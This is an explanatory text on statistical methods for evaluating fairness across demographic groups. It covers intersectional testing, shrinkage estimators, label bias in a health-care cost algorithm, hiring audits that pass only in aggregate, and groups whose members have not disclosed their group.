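Evaluators can reduce the number of tests by choosing the groups before they see the results. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for language models that stand in for survey respondents, with groups chosen according to the decision at stake. An electricity company studying when people charge their cars might compare households with and without a private charging point. Evaluators can also search one part of the data for groups with possible disparities and test only those groups in another part,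 much as Holstege and colleagues did with the Dutch student records.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Testing only a few groups is also risky, because a system can treat each broad group equally and still treat a combination of them very badly. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a system that selects only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the selection rates are as follows.

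| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An evaluator who compared men with women and Black people with white people would find no gap. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, whether or not anyone intended it. They found similar though less extreme violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that a 2019 follow-up study found the problem was common. Methods that equalised results for single attributes often left substantial gaps between intersectional groups.

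Testing combinations of attributes would remedy this, but the number of groups grows quickly. Seven racial categories, two sexes and five age bands make 70 groups, and recording whether each person has a disability doubles that to 140. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024. At 680 people per group, 140 groups would require 95,200 people even with perfect stratified sampling.

Dividing a real dataset by several attributes quickly produces very small groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients that included 2,689 women. Of these, 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those were Hispanic. Dividing the sample by race, sex and age produced 32 groups, of which 8 had fewer than 10 patients and nearly half had fewer than 25.

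Small groups also produce extreme results. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) evaluated a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients across 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The true positive rate ranged from 33% to 100%, partly because some groups were small. The study limited its main comparison to groups with at least 100 patients and five deaths, but five deaths are still too few for a precise estimate. If a model correctly predicted four of the five, the 95% Wilson interval for the true positive rate would run from 38% to 96%.

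Kearns and colleagues weight each disparity by the group's size. This reduces the statistical problem, because the amount of data needed then grows roughly in line with the number of attributes, not the number of groups. But the weighting also plays down serious harm to small groups.

Finding the worst-treated group is also computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient program can always find it, even if groups are simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Their proof also suggests a practical method, in which the evaluator trains a second model to predict the system's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If this model predicts better than chance, the people for whom it predicts rejection form a group that the system treats differently. Ordinary learning programs often find such groups in real data, though they are not guaranteed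 to.

The search also needs a limit on what counts as a group. Any imperfect system has a 100% error rate for the "group" of people it judged wrongly, so a search over all possible groups would always find such a group.

### Borrowing strength across groups

An evaluator with six Hispanic women over 80 in the test data can learn little from those six alone. Data on other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80 may add some information. Statisticians call using such data "borrowing strength". It usually leads to shrinkage, in which a small group's estimate moves towards the average of other groups.

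A method called empirical Bayes shows how this works. Its estimate for a group is

overall rate + w × (group's observed rate − overall rate), where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + SE²).

Here τ is the typical true difference between a group's rate and the overall rate, which the method estimates from all the groups. Suppose the overall error rate is 10% and τ is 3 points. For a group of 25 people, the standard error calculated from the overall rate is 6 points, so w is 9 ÷ (9 + 36), or 0.2. If the group's observed rate is 24%, its estimate falls to 12.8%. For a group of 2,500 people with the same observed rate, w is 0.96 and the estimate is 23.5%.

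Herlihy and colleagues developed a more flexible method, structured regression, which works in five steps.

1. Calculate each group's metric in the ordinary way, using only its own members.
2. Estimate how noisy each result is. The method assumes that the squared standard error equals a common value divided by the number of people in the group, and estimates that value from all the groups together.
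3. Describe each group with a list of features. For the diabetes data, these were ten indicators for single attributes, such as "Hispanic" or "female", another 32 for the individual intersectional groups, and seven other facts, such as the average number of earlier hospital stays.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts each group's metric from its features. The fit gives more weight to groups with less noisy results and penalises large coefficients, so a feature affects the estimates only if the data supports it.
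5. Choose the strength of the penalty by testing different values on held-back parts of the data.

In symbols, the fourth step chooses θ₀ and θ to minimise

Σ (θ₀ + θ · φₐ − Zₐ)² ÷ σₐ² + λ Σ |θⱼ|,

where Zₐ is the observed metric for group a, φₐ is its list of features, σₐ is its standard error and λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is zero, the method returns the ordinary separate results. If λ is very large, it gives every group the same value.

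Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on records from 130 American hospitals. They trained a model to predict which diabetes patients would return within 30 days, and treated its results on 73,988 other admissions as the truth. They then drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions and checked how closely each method's estimates matched the true values of six metrics for the 32 groups.

Structured regression was substantially more accurate than separate calculations, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. It was also more accurate than model-based metrics, an earlier method that models the system's scores. It performed about as well as empirical Bayes and the James–Stein estimator, a classic method that shrinks all groups' estimates by the same proportion. Structured regression tended to do best on small groups and empirical Bayes slightly better on large ones, so the choice depends largely on convenience.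 Structured regression can use additional facts about the groups and has an established way to calculate confidence intervals. On the diabetes data, those intervals were up to 20% narrower than the ordinary ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Model-based metrics produced even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

The second dataset contained 4,282 recordings made by only 105 people and transcribed by speech recognisers from five companies. When Herlihy and colleagues treated every recording as independent, they found evidence that race and gender had a combined effect on word error rates beyond their separate effects. When they averaged each speaker's recordings first, that evidence disappeared, although the separate effects remained. They concluded that 105 speakers were too few to show a combined effect, not that there was none.

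Customers of the same system can also improve their estimates by combining information. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs only each customer's group averages and counts, so customers do not have to share individual records. The paper tests it on an income-prediction model trained on Californian census data and used in 49 other states and Puerto Rico. With a tenth of the data, combining information from the 50 places halved the typical error compared with separate calculations, and made the estimates worse in only two places. On speech data divided into 20 simulated customers, separate calculations had errors 2 to 3.5 times as large as SureMap's. For a single customer, SureMap was also more accurate than structured regression on the diabetes and Adult data.

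These gains are averages over many groups, and the method can be misleading for a particular group. If the true error rate of the 25 people in the earlier example is 24%, empirical Bayes will still estimate about 13% on average, reducing a gap of 14 points to 3. Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage biases results towards less disparity and could make a system look fairer than it is. The risk is greatest for a small group that the system treats differently from all similar groups. In the gerrymandering example, Black people and women each have a selection rate of 50%, so a method that borrows data from both groups would move the estimate for Black women from 0% towards 50%. Structured regression can avoid this because it has a separate indicator for each intersectional group, but if the data include few Black women, the penalty may remove the effect of their indicator.

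For this reason, an evaluator who uses shrinkage should also publish the unadjusted rate and count for each group. Readers can then see whether a reassuring figure comes from the group's own results or mostly from other groups' results.

### Reporting "not enough data"

Roy and colleagues point out that an audit may find no gap because none exists, because it examined the wrong features, or because a group was too small to reveal one. The reported result can look the same in all three cases. With 100 people per group, for example, a test has 80% power only if the gap is at least as large as that between rates of 10% and 25%. If a report on such a test gives only "no significant difference" as the result, readers may take it as evidence of equality.

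Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. If a lender rejects 90% of all applicants, it will reject every member of a group of 20 about 12% of the time by chance. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated that at this rejection rate, even if every member of a group is rejected, the group must have at least 35 members for the difference to be statistically significant. They call smaller sizes the "no-power" zone.

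They also show why a fixed limit, such as flagging any gap above 10 points, works badly. They randomly divided the COMPAS data 20 times, and one small group exceeded the limit in about half of the divisions. Their test, which takes group size into account, gave the same result each time. On Adult, a large group had a statistically significant gap that was below the limit.

An evaluator can tell these cases apart with a confidence interval for the gap. The table compares four groups with a reference group of 10,000 people whose error rate is 10%. In this example, a gap counts as important if it exceeds 5 percentage points.

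| People in the group | Error rate | Gap | 95% interval for the gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.2% | 0.2 points | −0.6 to 1.0 | No gap that matters |
| 10,000 | 12% | 2 points | 1.1 to 2.9 | A real gap, but below the limit |
| 1,000 | 18% | 8 points | 5.5 to 10.5 | A gap above the limit |
| 50 | 12% | 2 points | −7.0 to 11.0 | Not enough data |

The second and fourth groups have the same observed gap but require different conclusions, and cases like the fourth are not rare. In *Same Model, Different People*, the interval included the 5-point limit for 17 of 60 pass-or-fail verdicts, some of which also changed when the researchers reran the same model with different numerical settings. Herlihy and colleagues tested for differences between groups in false negative rates in the diabetes data and found none, but the intervals were so wide that they concluded the sample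 was too small, not that the rates were equal. Kutzner and colleagues warn that 30 respondents cannot support a strong claim in either direction. With 3 errors among 30 people, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5% to 26%.

Many evaluators set a minimum group size. *Same Model, Different People* requires 100 records to compare selection rates, plus 30 people with each true outcome to compare error rates. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox, lets users choose the minimum size and the largest number of attributes to combine. Evaluators should set these limits before seeing the results, so that they can't choose a minimum that removes a group with embarrassing results.

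Lum and colleagues object that leaving out small groups may further marginalise the people in them. Merging these groups into an "other" category is little better, because the merged rate may not describe any of them. A report can avoid both problems by listing every group, including those below the minimum, with the number of people tested, the number with each true outcome, and the words "not enough data" where a rate would mislead. The developer can also use the list to see which groups to recruit for the next test.

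## What a gap between groups does and does not show

A large enough test can establish that a system performs differently for two groups. Neither such a gap nor its absence is enough to show whether the system is fair, though evaluators often treat a gap as evidence of unfairness and its absence as evidence of fairness. A system can handle every kind of case equally well for both groups and still make more errors on one group overall. It can also have equal overall error rates while doing worse for one group on every kind of case.

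### Differences in case mix

Suppose a program checks X-rays for a lung disease. In both groups of patients, it makes errors on 5% of easy cases and 25% of hard ones. But group A has mostly easy cases and group B mostly hard ones.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9% |
| Group B | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 25% = 17% |

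The difference in case mix accounts for the whole gap of 8 points. An evaluator can check this by reweighting both groups' results to a common mix:

adjusted error rate = Σ (group's error rate on cases of type v) × (share of type v in the common mix).

If 60% of cases were easy in both groups, each would have an error rate of 13%.

The choice of common mix matters when the program also does worse for one group within a case type. If the error rate on B's hard cases were 30%, B's overall rate would be 20%, 11 points above A's. Reweighting to A's mix would reduce the gap to 1 point, while reweighting to B's mix would leave 3 points, because B has more of the hard cases on which the program treats the groups differently. Publishing the error rate for each case type lets readers see where that difference occurs.

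Case mix can also hide a disparity. In the next example, the program does worse for group A on both easy and hard cases, but A has so many easy cases that the overall rates are equal.

| | Share of easy cases | Errors, easy cases | Errors, hard cases | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 12.5% | 35% | 17% |
| Group B | 40% | 5% | 25% | 17% |

### When to adjust

Whether to adjust depends on why the mix of cases differs between groups. Suppose group B's error rate is higher only because many of its members live near a specialist hospital that receives complicated cases from the whole region. An adjusted comparison is then a better test of the program, since the gap comes from how doctors refer patients.

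Now suppose B's cases are hard because its clinics have old X-ray machines, or because its members wait longer to see a doctor and arrive with several illnesses. The adjusted gap is still zero, but the adjustment has removed the effect of unequal care. A report that gave only the adjusted figure would hide an injustice. B's patients still get a wrong answer 17% of the time, and the hospital might be able to help them, for example by having a second doctor check every hard case.

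Cases can also be hard because of how developers built the program. The face detector in an earlier example did worse on darker skin, whatever a person's race. Adjusting for skin tone would eliminate its racial gap but hide the failure on darker skin, which the evaluation should find. Evaluators therefore shouldn't adjust for a characteristic just because it predicts errors.

Kusner and Loftus, in a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, point out that many causal explanations can fit the same dataset, so researchers also need experiments and expert knowledge. In their example, a lender approves the same share of people who repay, whether or not they have a disability. This equalises true positive rates, a metric that already adjusts for the true outcome. But employers who discriminate against disabled people may have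 made it harder for them to repay, and the metric does not capture that.

### Why even the best predictor performs unequally

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) examines the best possible predictor, whose score R is the true probability that Y = 1 given the information it receives. Even this predictor makes errors. If 20% of people with certain symptoms have a disease, the best score for all of them is 20%, and a prediction of "no disease" will be wrong for a fifth of them. A group with more uncertain cases like these will have more errors.

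Pfohl and colleagues assume at first that the data represents the population and records outcomes correctly, and that the goal is to predict accurately for every group. Even then, the best predictor does not guarantee equal average performance across groups in any of the settings they study. The settings involve four basic ways groups can differ. In two of them, the inputs cause the outcome, as smoking causes lung disease, and in the other two, the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms.

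| Shift | What differs between groups | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | The inputs | The chance of the outcome for people with the same inputs | Group B has more smokers, but smoking is equally dangerous in both groups |
| Outcome | The chance of the outcome for people with the same inputs | The inputs | Both groups smoke equally, but B breathes more polluted air, which nobody recorded |
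| Label | How common the outcome is | The inputs of people with the same outcome | The disease is more common in B but causes the same symptoms |
| Presentation | The inputs of people with the same outcome | How common the outcome is | The disease is equally common but causes different symptoms in B |

Groups can also differ in both their inputs and how those inputs relate to the outcome, which Pfohl and colleagues call a complex shift.

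They then ask which fairness criteria the best predictor is certain to meet. One is sufficiency, where people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome in every group. Another is separation, where people with the same true outcome have the same distribution of scores in every group, so true and false positive rates are equal across groups at any threshold. The answer depends partly on whether the model receives the demographic attribute A as an input.

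| Shift | Sufficiency guaranteed? | Separation guaranteed? | Reweighting that removes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Yes | No | By inputs or by score |
| Outcome | Only if the model uses A | No | By score, if the model uses A |
| Label | Only if the model uses A | Only if the model does not use A | By true outcome if the model does not use A, by score if it does |
| Presentation | Only if the model uses A | No | By score, if the model uses A |

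Under outcome shift, for example, a model without A gives smokers in both groups the same score, which is too low for the group that breathes polluted air and too high for the other. Adding A corrects both scores.

The best predictor is certain to have the same true and false positive rates in every group only under label shift, and only if it doesn't use A. The hiring program in an earlier example had equal rates in both groups, although a selected trainee had a 77% chance of passing the exam in group 1 and only a 47% chance in group 2. Suppose the program's decision is the only evidence about each trainee besides their group. A second program that used both, and selected only people more likely to pass than fail, would select nobody from group 2. Accuracy for that group would rise from 89% to 90%, but the true positive rate would fall from 80% to zero.

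A developer can therefore create a gap in error rates by making a model more accurate, so the gap is not proof of a badly built model. The added accuracy doesn't make the gap acceptable, since the trainees who would have passed still lose their chance.

Leaving group membership, A, out of a model's inputs makes little difference if the other inputs reveal it. When members of different groups have almost no inputs in common, a model can in effect learn a separate rule for each group.

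### Weighted evaluation

Pfohl and colleagues recommend supplementing an ordinary disaggregated evaluation with a weighted one. The evaluator chooses a variable V that might explain a gap, such as case difficulty, and gives each person in the whole test set a weight equal to the probability that someone with their value of V belongs to the group in question. For group B, the calculation is

T = B's error rate − (Σ wᵢ × errorᵢ) ÷ (Σ wᵢ), where wᵢ = P(B | Vᵢ).

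Here errorᵢ is 1 if the system was wrong about person i and 0 otherwise. Suppose the X-ray test included 1,000 people from each group. B accounts for 400 of the 1,200 easy cases and 600 of the 800 hard ones, so the weights are 1/3 for easy cases and 3/4 for hard ones. Weighted this way, the whole test set counts as 400 easy cases and 600 hard ones and has an error rate of 17%. That equals B's own rate, so T is zero, and case difficulty explains B's result. These weights never exceed 1, whereas other schemes divide by these probabilities, so a few unusual people can dominate the result.

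Testing whether T is zero is a form of conditional independence test. It checks whether, among people with the same V, group membership is unrelated to scores and outcomes. If V is the inputs and the model doesn't use A, the test shows whether group membership would help predict the outcome once the inputs are known. If V is the score, the test checks for sufficiency.

Under covariate shift, any model that doesn't use A will pass an evaluation reweighted by inputs, however inaccurate it is. For example, if better training reduced errors on hard X-rays from 25% to 10%, group B would benefit most, but T would be zero both before and after. An evaluator also needs to ask whether a better model is possible.

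Pfohl and colleagues checked their theory by simulating 70,000 records for each setting, training models on 50,000 and testing them on the rest. The results generally matched the theory. Adding A to the model's inputs improved its predictions in every setting except covariate shift and the one in which the other inputs already revealed the group. However, it often raised the false positive rate along with the true positive rate. For models without A, reweighting by inputs removed the gap only in those two settings.

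They also trained models on Californian census survey data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. Outcomes varied widely between racial and ethnic groups. For instance, 50% of white people in the data earned more than $50,000, compared with 20% of Hispanic people. Differences in inputs such as education, occupation and working hours explained much of the gap between groups in how well the models predicted income. These differences generally did not explain the gap for insurance, and adding race or ethnicity improved insurance predictions for nearly all groups.

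On the income task, scores were less reliable for the smallest group, which combined Native Americans, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders. Adding race as an input did not solve this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have had too few people from this group to learn from. The finding also illustrates the theory's main weakness, which is that it describes the best possible predictor, while real models fall short of that. The method cannot yet separate errors caused by limited data from those that no model could avoid.

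### Looking for the cause of a gap

An evaluator who suspects a particular cause can design the comparison to isolate it. Koenecke and colleagues did this in a study of speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They collected 19.8 hours of speech from five American cities and matched the Black and white speakers by age and gender, so neither factor could explain a difference. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

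The gap in speech recognition errors between Black and white speakers was just as large when they said identical phrases, so Koenecke and colleagues attributed it to the programs' acoustic models. In a separate test, language models predicted the Black speakers' wording better than the white speakers', which makes unfamiliar wording an unlikely cause.

Grammar may still cause some errors. Martin and Tang (2020) tested two speech recognisers on more than 100 hours of African American English, looking at the habitual "be", which describes something a person does regularly, as in "she be working". The recognisers made more errors on this "be" and the words around it than on other uses of "be", even after Martin and Tang accounted for noise and the speed of speech. They compared sentences within one dialect, so their results do not measure how much the habitual "be" adds to the gap between Black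 and white speakers. Both studies can be right if the habitual "be" is uncommon. Phrases that speakers of both races use will rarely include it, so the identical-phrase test could not have detected these errors.

Knowing the cause helps developers decide how to fix the gap, in this case probably by training on more speech from Black speakers. The errors affect users whatever the cause. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) found in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* that such failures made African American users feel "othered", a harm that a word error rate does not measure.

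### People missing from the data

Inferring fairness from equal performance is especially risky when some people are missing from the test data. The resulting distortion, which statisticians call selection bias, can affect both the model and its evaluation if they use data from the same source.

For example, suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups all have the same inputs, and 100 people in each group have a disease. Medical records include 80% of the healthy people in both groups. They include half of the ill people in group 1 but only a quarter of those in group 2, perhaps because members of group 2 see doctors less often. Pfohl and colleagues used these inclusion rates in one of their simulations.

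| | Ill people in the records | Healthy people in the records | Apparent risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50 | 720 | 6.5% | 10% |
| Group 2 | 25 | 720 | 3.4% | 10% |

A model that fits these records well will give the two groups scores of about 6.5% and 3.4%. An evaluator with the same records will find that the scores match the recorded outcomes in both groups. In reality, the model underestimates the risk for everyone, and more so for group 2.

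The effect depends on what determines who is in the data. If inclusion depends only on inputs or group membership, the best predictor that uses A still gives accurate scores in the full population, although its average performance may change. If inclusion depends only on the outcome, the predictor's scores will be wrong, but people with the same score will still have the same risk in every group. If inclusion depends on the outcome together with the inputs or the group, as in the table, people with the same score may have different risks in different groups. An auditor cannot tell from the records alone which case applies.

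### Outcomes that measure the wrong thing

A system can also predict a recorded outcome equally well for every group even when that outcome is a poor measure of what matters. This problem is called label bias, where "label" means the outcome Y, not the demographic label. The best-known example is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, programs of this type scored about 200 million people a year.

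The program was supposed to find patients with complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs. It did not use race as an input. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital and linked them to the patients' bills, diagnoses, laboratory results and self-reported race.

The program's scores predicted costs almost equally well for Black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. An evaluator who checked only the cost predictions would have found little wrong.

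But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure. The program underestimated their needs because it accurately predicted their costs, which were $1,801 lower per year than those of white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, as well as discrimination and mistrust of the health system, to explain the lower costs.

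To measure the effect on who got help, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Among patients who qualified automatically, the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

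| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could have defended any of these outcomes as a measure of who would benefit, but the Black share of the group nearly doubled from the first outcome to the last. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, write that replacing costs with a closer measure of need raised the share to 46.5%, but that figure comes from the simulated swaps. When Obermeyer and colleagues actually changed the predicted outcome, the share rose from 14.1% to 26.7%.

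Ragnedda and Ruiu's main point still holds. They describe the program as "competently predicting the wrong thing" and argue that auditors should ask who chose the goal and what alternatives they considered. A technical check might not reveal the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a reliable measure.

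The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting a combination of health and cost instead, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Later research has shown that label bias can also undermine the usual advice to give a model as much information as possible. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) discuss models that predict arrests when courts want to predict crimes. Suppose two people each have four past arrests, but police make an arrest for half of all offences in the first person's neighbourhood and a tenth in the second's. That implies about 8 past offences for the first person and 40 for the second. A model given the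 neighbourhood may correctly predict more future arrests for the first person, and so rank the less frequent offender as the greater risk. Leaving out the neighbourhood would make the model worse at predicting arrests but could make it better at predicting crime.

Evaluators may not need a huge dataset to compare possible outcomes. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) revisits the costs example and reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased of the three outcomes in the table from 1,024 patients, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. But the method can compare cost only with alternatives already recorded in the data.

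### Hiring tools that passed in aggregate

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found disparities in real hiring decisions that merged results had hidden. The study covers 4.2 million job applications, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, that the company pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. A model for each position then either recommended them or did not.

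Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result for all applications combined. But American guidelines apply the rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for every position with enough applicants who had stated their race. They flagged a position only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap remained statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

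| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |

If these positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most-recommended group, another 40,833 applications would have gone forward.

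In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana, a co-author of the study, explains the masking with a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Suppose the model recommends 80% of Black applicants for the warehouse job and 40% for the finance job, and 60% of white applicants for each. If equal numbers of each group apply for each job, both groups have an overall rate of 60%, but the Black rate for the finance job is only 0.67 times the white rate.

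In the published counts, only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against white applicants, so strong biases in the opposite direction cannot explain much of the masking. More of it probably came from averaging the worst positions with many others where the gap was small.

The company aimed to remove bias from each model before use, and outside researchers it funded confirmed that developers had constrained seven models during training to avoid adverse impact. These steps did not guarantee equal results among the people who later applied.

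The study compares selection rates but has no data on who would have done the jobs well, so it cannot show whether the models were less accurate for Black or Asian applicants. Adverse impact can justify an investigation under American law but does not prove that an employer broke the law. The findings may also not apply to companies that screen applicants by CV instead of with games.

New York City's audit law could allow the same masking. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from several employers, and that its worked example appears to combine all the data before calculating the ratios. They recommend that auditors calculate ratios separately for each position.

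### The further data these checks need

Investigating what a gap means requires more data than measuring it, and the extra information must usually be linked to the same people.

| Question | Additional data |
|---|---|
| Does case mix explain the gap? | Each person's inputs or type of case, linked to A |
| Do overall results hide gaps within jobs or hospitals? | The job or hospital for each record, linked to A |
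| Does the recorded outcome measure what matters? | A closer measure of the outcome, for at least a sample of each group |
| Does the data leave people out unevenly? | Who could have been in the data and who was included, by group, with true outcomes for a sample of those left out |

The last item is often the hardest to get. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and see how many repay, but it would lose money on some of them. A hospital could offer tests to people who had not seen a doctor, though some would decline.

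Dividing the results further also increases sampling error. Bommasani and colleagues started with millions of applications but could test fewer than half of the positions for adverse impact against Black applicants, because they required at least 30 applicants with a stated race and about 60% of applicants had no race on record.

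## When only some people have disclosed their group

When a company makes a question about race or sex optional, many people skip it. The company then has a result for everyone but a group label for only some. An evaluator can compare groups among the people who answered, but the system may have treated those who skipped it differently.

People decline to answer for various reasons. Wang and colleagues mention those who think their gender is irrelevant to a health survey, and job applicants who hide it because they fear discrimination in a field dominated by the opposite sex. These reasons determine whether the missing labels distort the comparison.

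### Three patterns of missing labels

Statisticians distinguish three patterns.

| Pattern | What determines who discloses | Effect on a group's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the people or their results, as when a computer fault deletes a random tenth of the labels | Correct on average, but less precise |
| Missing at random | Only facts recorded for everyone, such as job seniority or whether the system made an error | Can be wrong, but weighting can correct it |
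| Missing not at random | Something not recorded for everyone, which may be the group itself | Can be wrong by an unknown amount |

Group data are "missing at random" when disclosure is unrelated to group membership among people with the same recorded facts. The term, which *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) traces to a 1976 paper by Rubin, is confusing because disclosure can still depend on those recorded facts. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, a study of how to monitor hiring software, consider it nearly impossible for voluntary disclosure to be completely random. They think it quite possible that disclosure depends on the group itself, for example because members of a minority are less willing to answer.

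Different disclosure rates between groups do not by themselves bias a group's estimated error rate. Suppose 10% of group A and 5% of group B disclose, but within each group, disclosure is unrelated to the system's errors. The labels are missing not at random, and B will look smaller relative to A than it is. B's error rate among those who disclosed is still correct on average, though less precise. The estimate is biased when errors and disclosure are related within the group.

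### How disclosure can hide a gap

Suppose a system judges 10,000 people from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 10% of people disclose their group, whether or not they suffered an error. In group B, 5% of people who suffered an error disclose their group, compared with 10% of the rest, perhaps because a bad experience made them trust the company less.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
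| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People who suffered an error | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| True error rate | 10% | 20% |
| Disclosed, with an error | 100 | 100 |
| Disclosed, without an error | 900 | 800 |
| Observed error rate | 10% | 11.1% |

A true gap of 10 percentage points looks like 1.1 points. If p is the group's true error rate, d₁ the disclosure rate of people who suffered an error and d₀ that of everyone else, then

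observed error rate = (p × d₁) ÷ (p × d₁ + (1 − p) × d₀).

For group B, the observed error rate is 0.01 ÷ 0.09, or 11.1%. The distortion can also inflate the rate. If anger about errors led the affected members of B to disclose at a rate of 20%, the observed error rate would be 33.3%.

The 95% confidence interval for the observed gap, about −1.7 to 3.9 points, excludes the true value, and a larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Higher disclosure does not necessarily help either, because the observed rate depends on the ratio of d₁ to d₀. If d₁ rose to 40% and d₀ to 80%, the observed rate would still be 11.1%.

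To check whether group labels are missing completely at random, the evaluator can calculate the error rate of everyone who did not disclose, which requires no group labels. This is a better check than comparing disclosure rates, which are similar here (10% of A and 9% of B). The error rate is 2,800 out of 18,100, or 15.5%, for those who did not disclose, compared with 10.5% for those who did. The difference shows that the labels are not missing completely at random. Similar error rates would be weaker evidence that they are, since opposite distortions in the two groups could cancel out.

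Some evaluators run their analysis both with and without the people whose group is unknown. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes such a check on software that helps decide whether a health insurer will cover a treatment. When the evaluators adjusted for other demographic attributes, the results for sex, age and socioeconomic status changed little whether they kept or dropped people for whom those other attributes were "Unknown". However, this check cannot reveal the missing attributes, and both versions could be wrong in the same way.

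### Correcting for who discloses

A propensity score is the estimated probability that a person with certain recorded characteristics will disclose. An evaluator can estimate it because the company knows who answered and who did not. Each person who disclosed then receives a weight of one divided by their propensity score. Someone with a score of 5% counts as 20 people, standing in for 19 similar people who did not answer. The corrected error rate for group B is

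(Σ errorᵢ ÷ eᵢ) ÷ (Σ 1 ÷ eᵢ),

where the sums cover members of B who disclosed, eᵢ is person i's propensity score, and errorᵢ is 1 if the system was wrong about that person and 0 otherwise.

The table applies this to the same 20,000 people. The evaluator bases the scores on whether the system made an error.

| Who discloses less after an error | Observed rates, A and B | Observed gap | Corrected rates, A and B | Corrected gap |
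|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of both groups | 5.3% and 11.1% | 5.8 points | 10% and 20% | 10 points |
| Only members of B | 10% and 11.1% | 1.1 points | 14.3% and 15.8% | 1.5 points |

The correction works perfectly if errors halve disclosure in both groups, because the labels are then missing at random, but it fails if errors halve disclosure only in B. The evaluator can see that 6.7% of all people with errors disclosed their group, but not that the rate was 10% in A and 5% in B. Everyone with an error therefore gets the same weight of 15, which is too high for A and too low for B. The weighted records still add up to 20,000 people and 3,000 errors, so checking them against the system's totals would not expose the mistake. They imply that A has 10,500 members and B has 9,500, so a reliable outside count of the groups would show that something was wrong, but not how to fix it.

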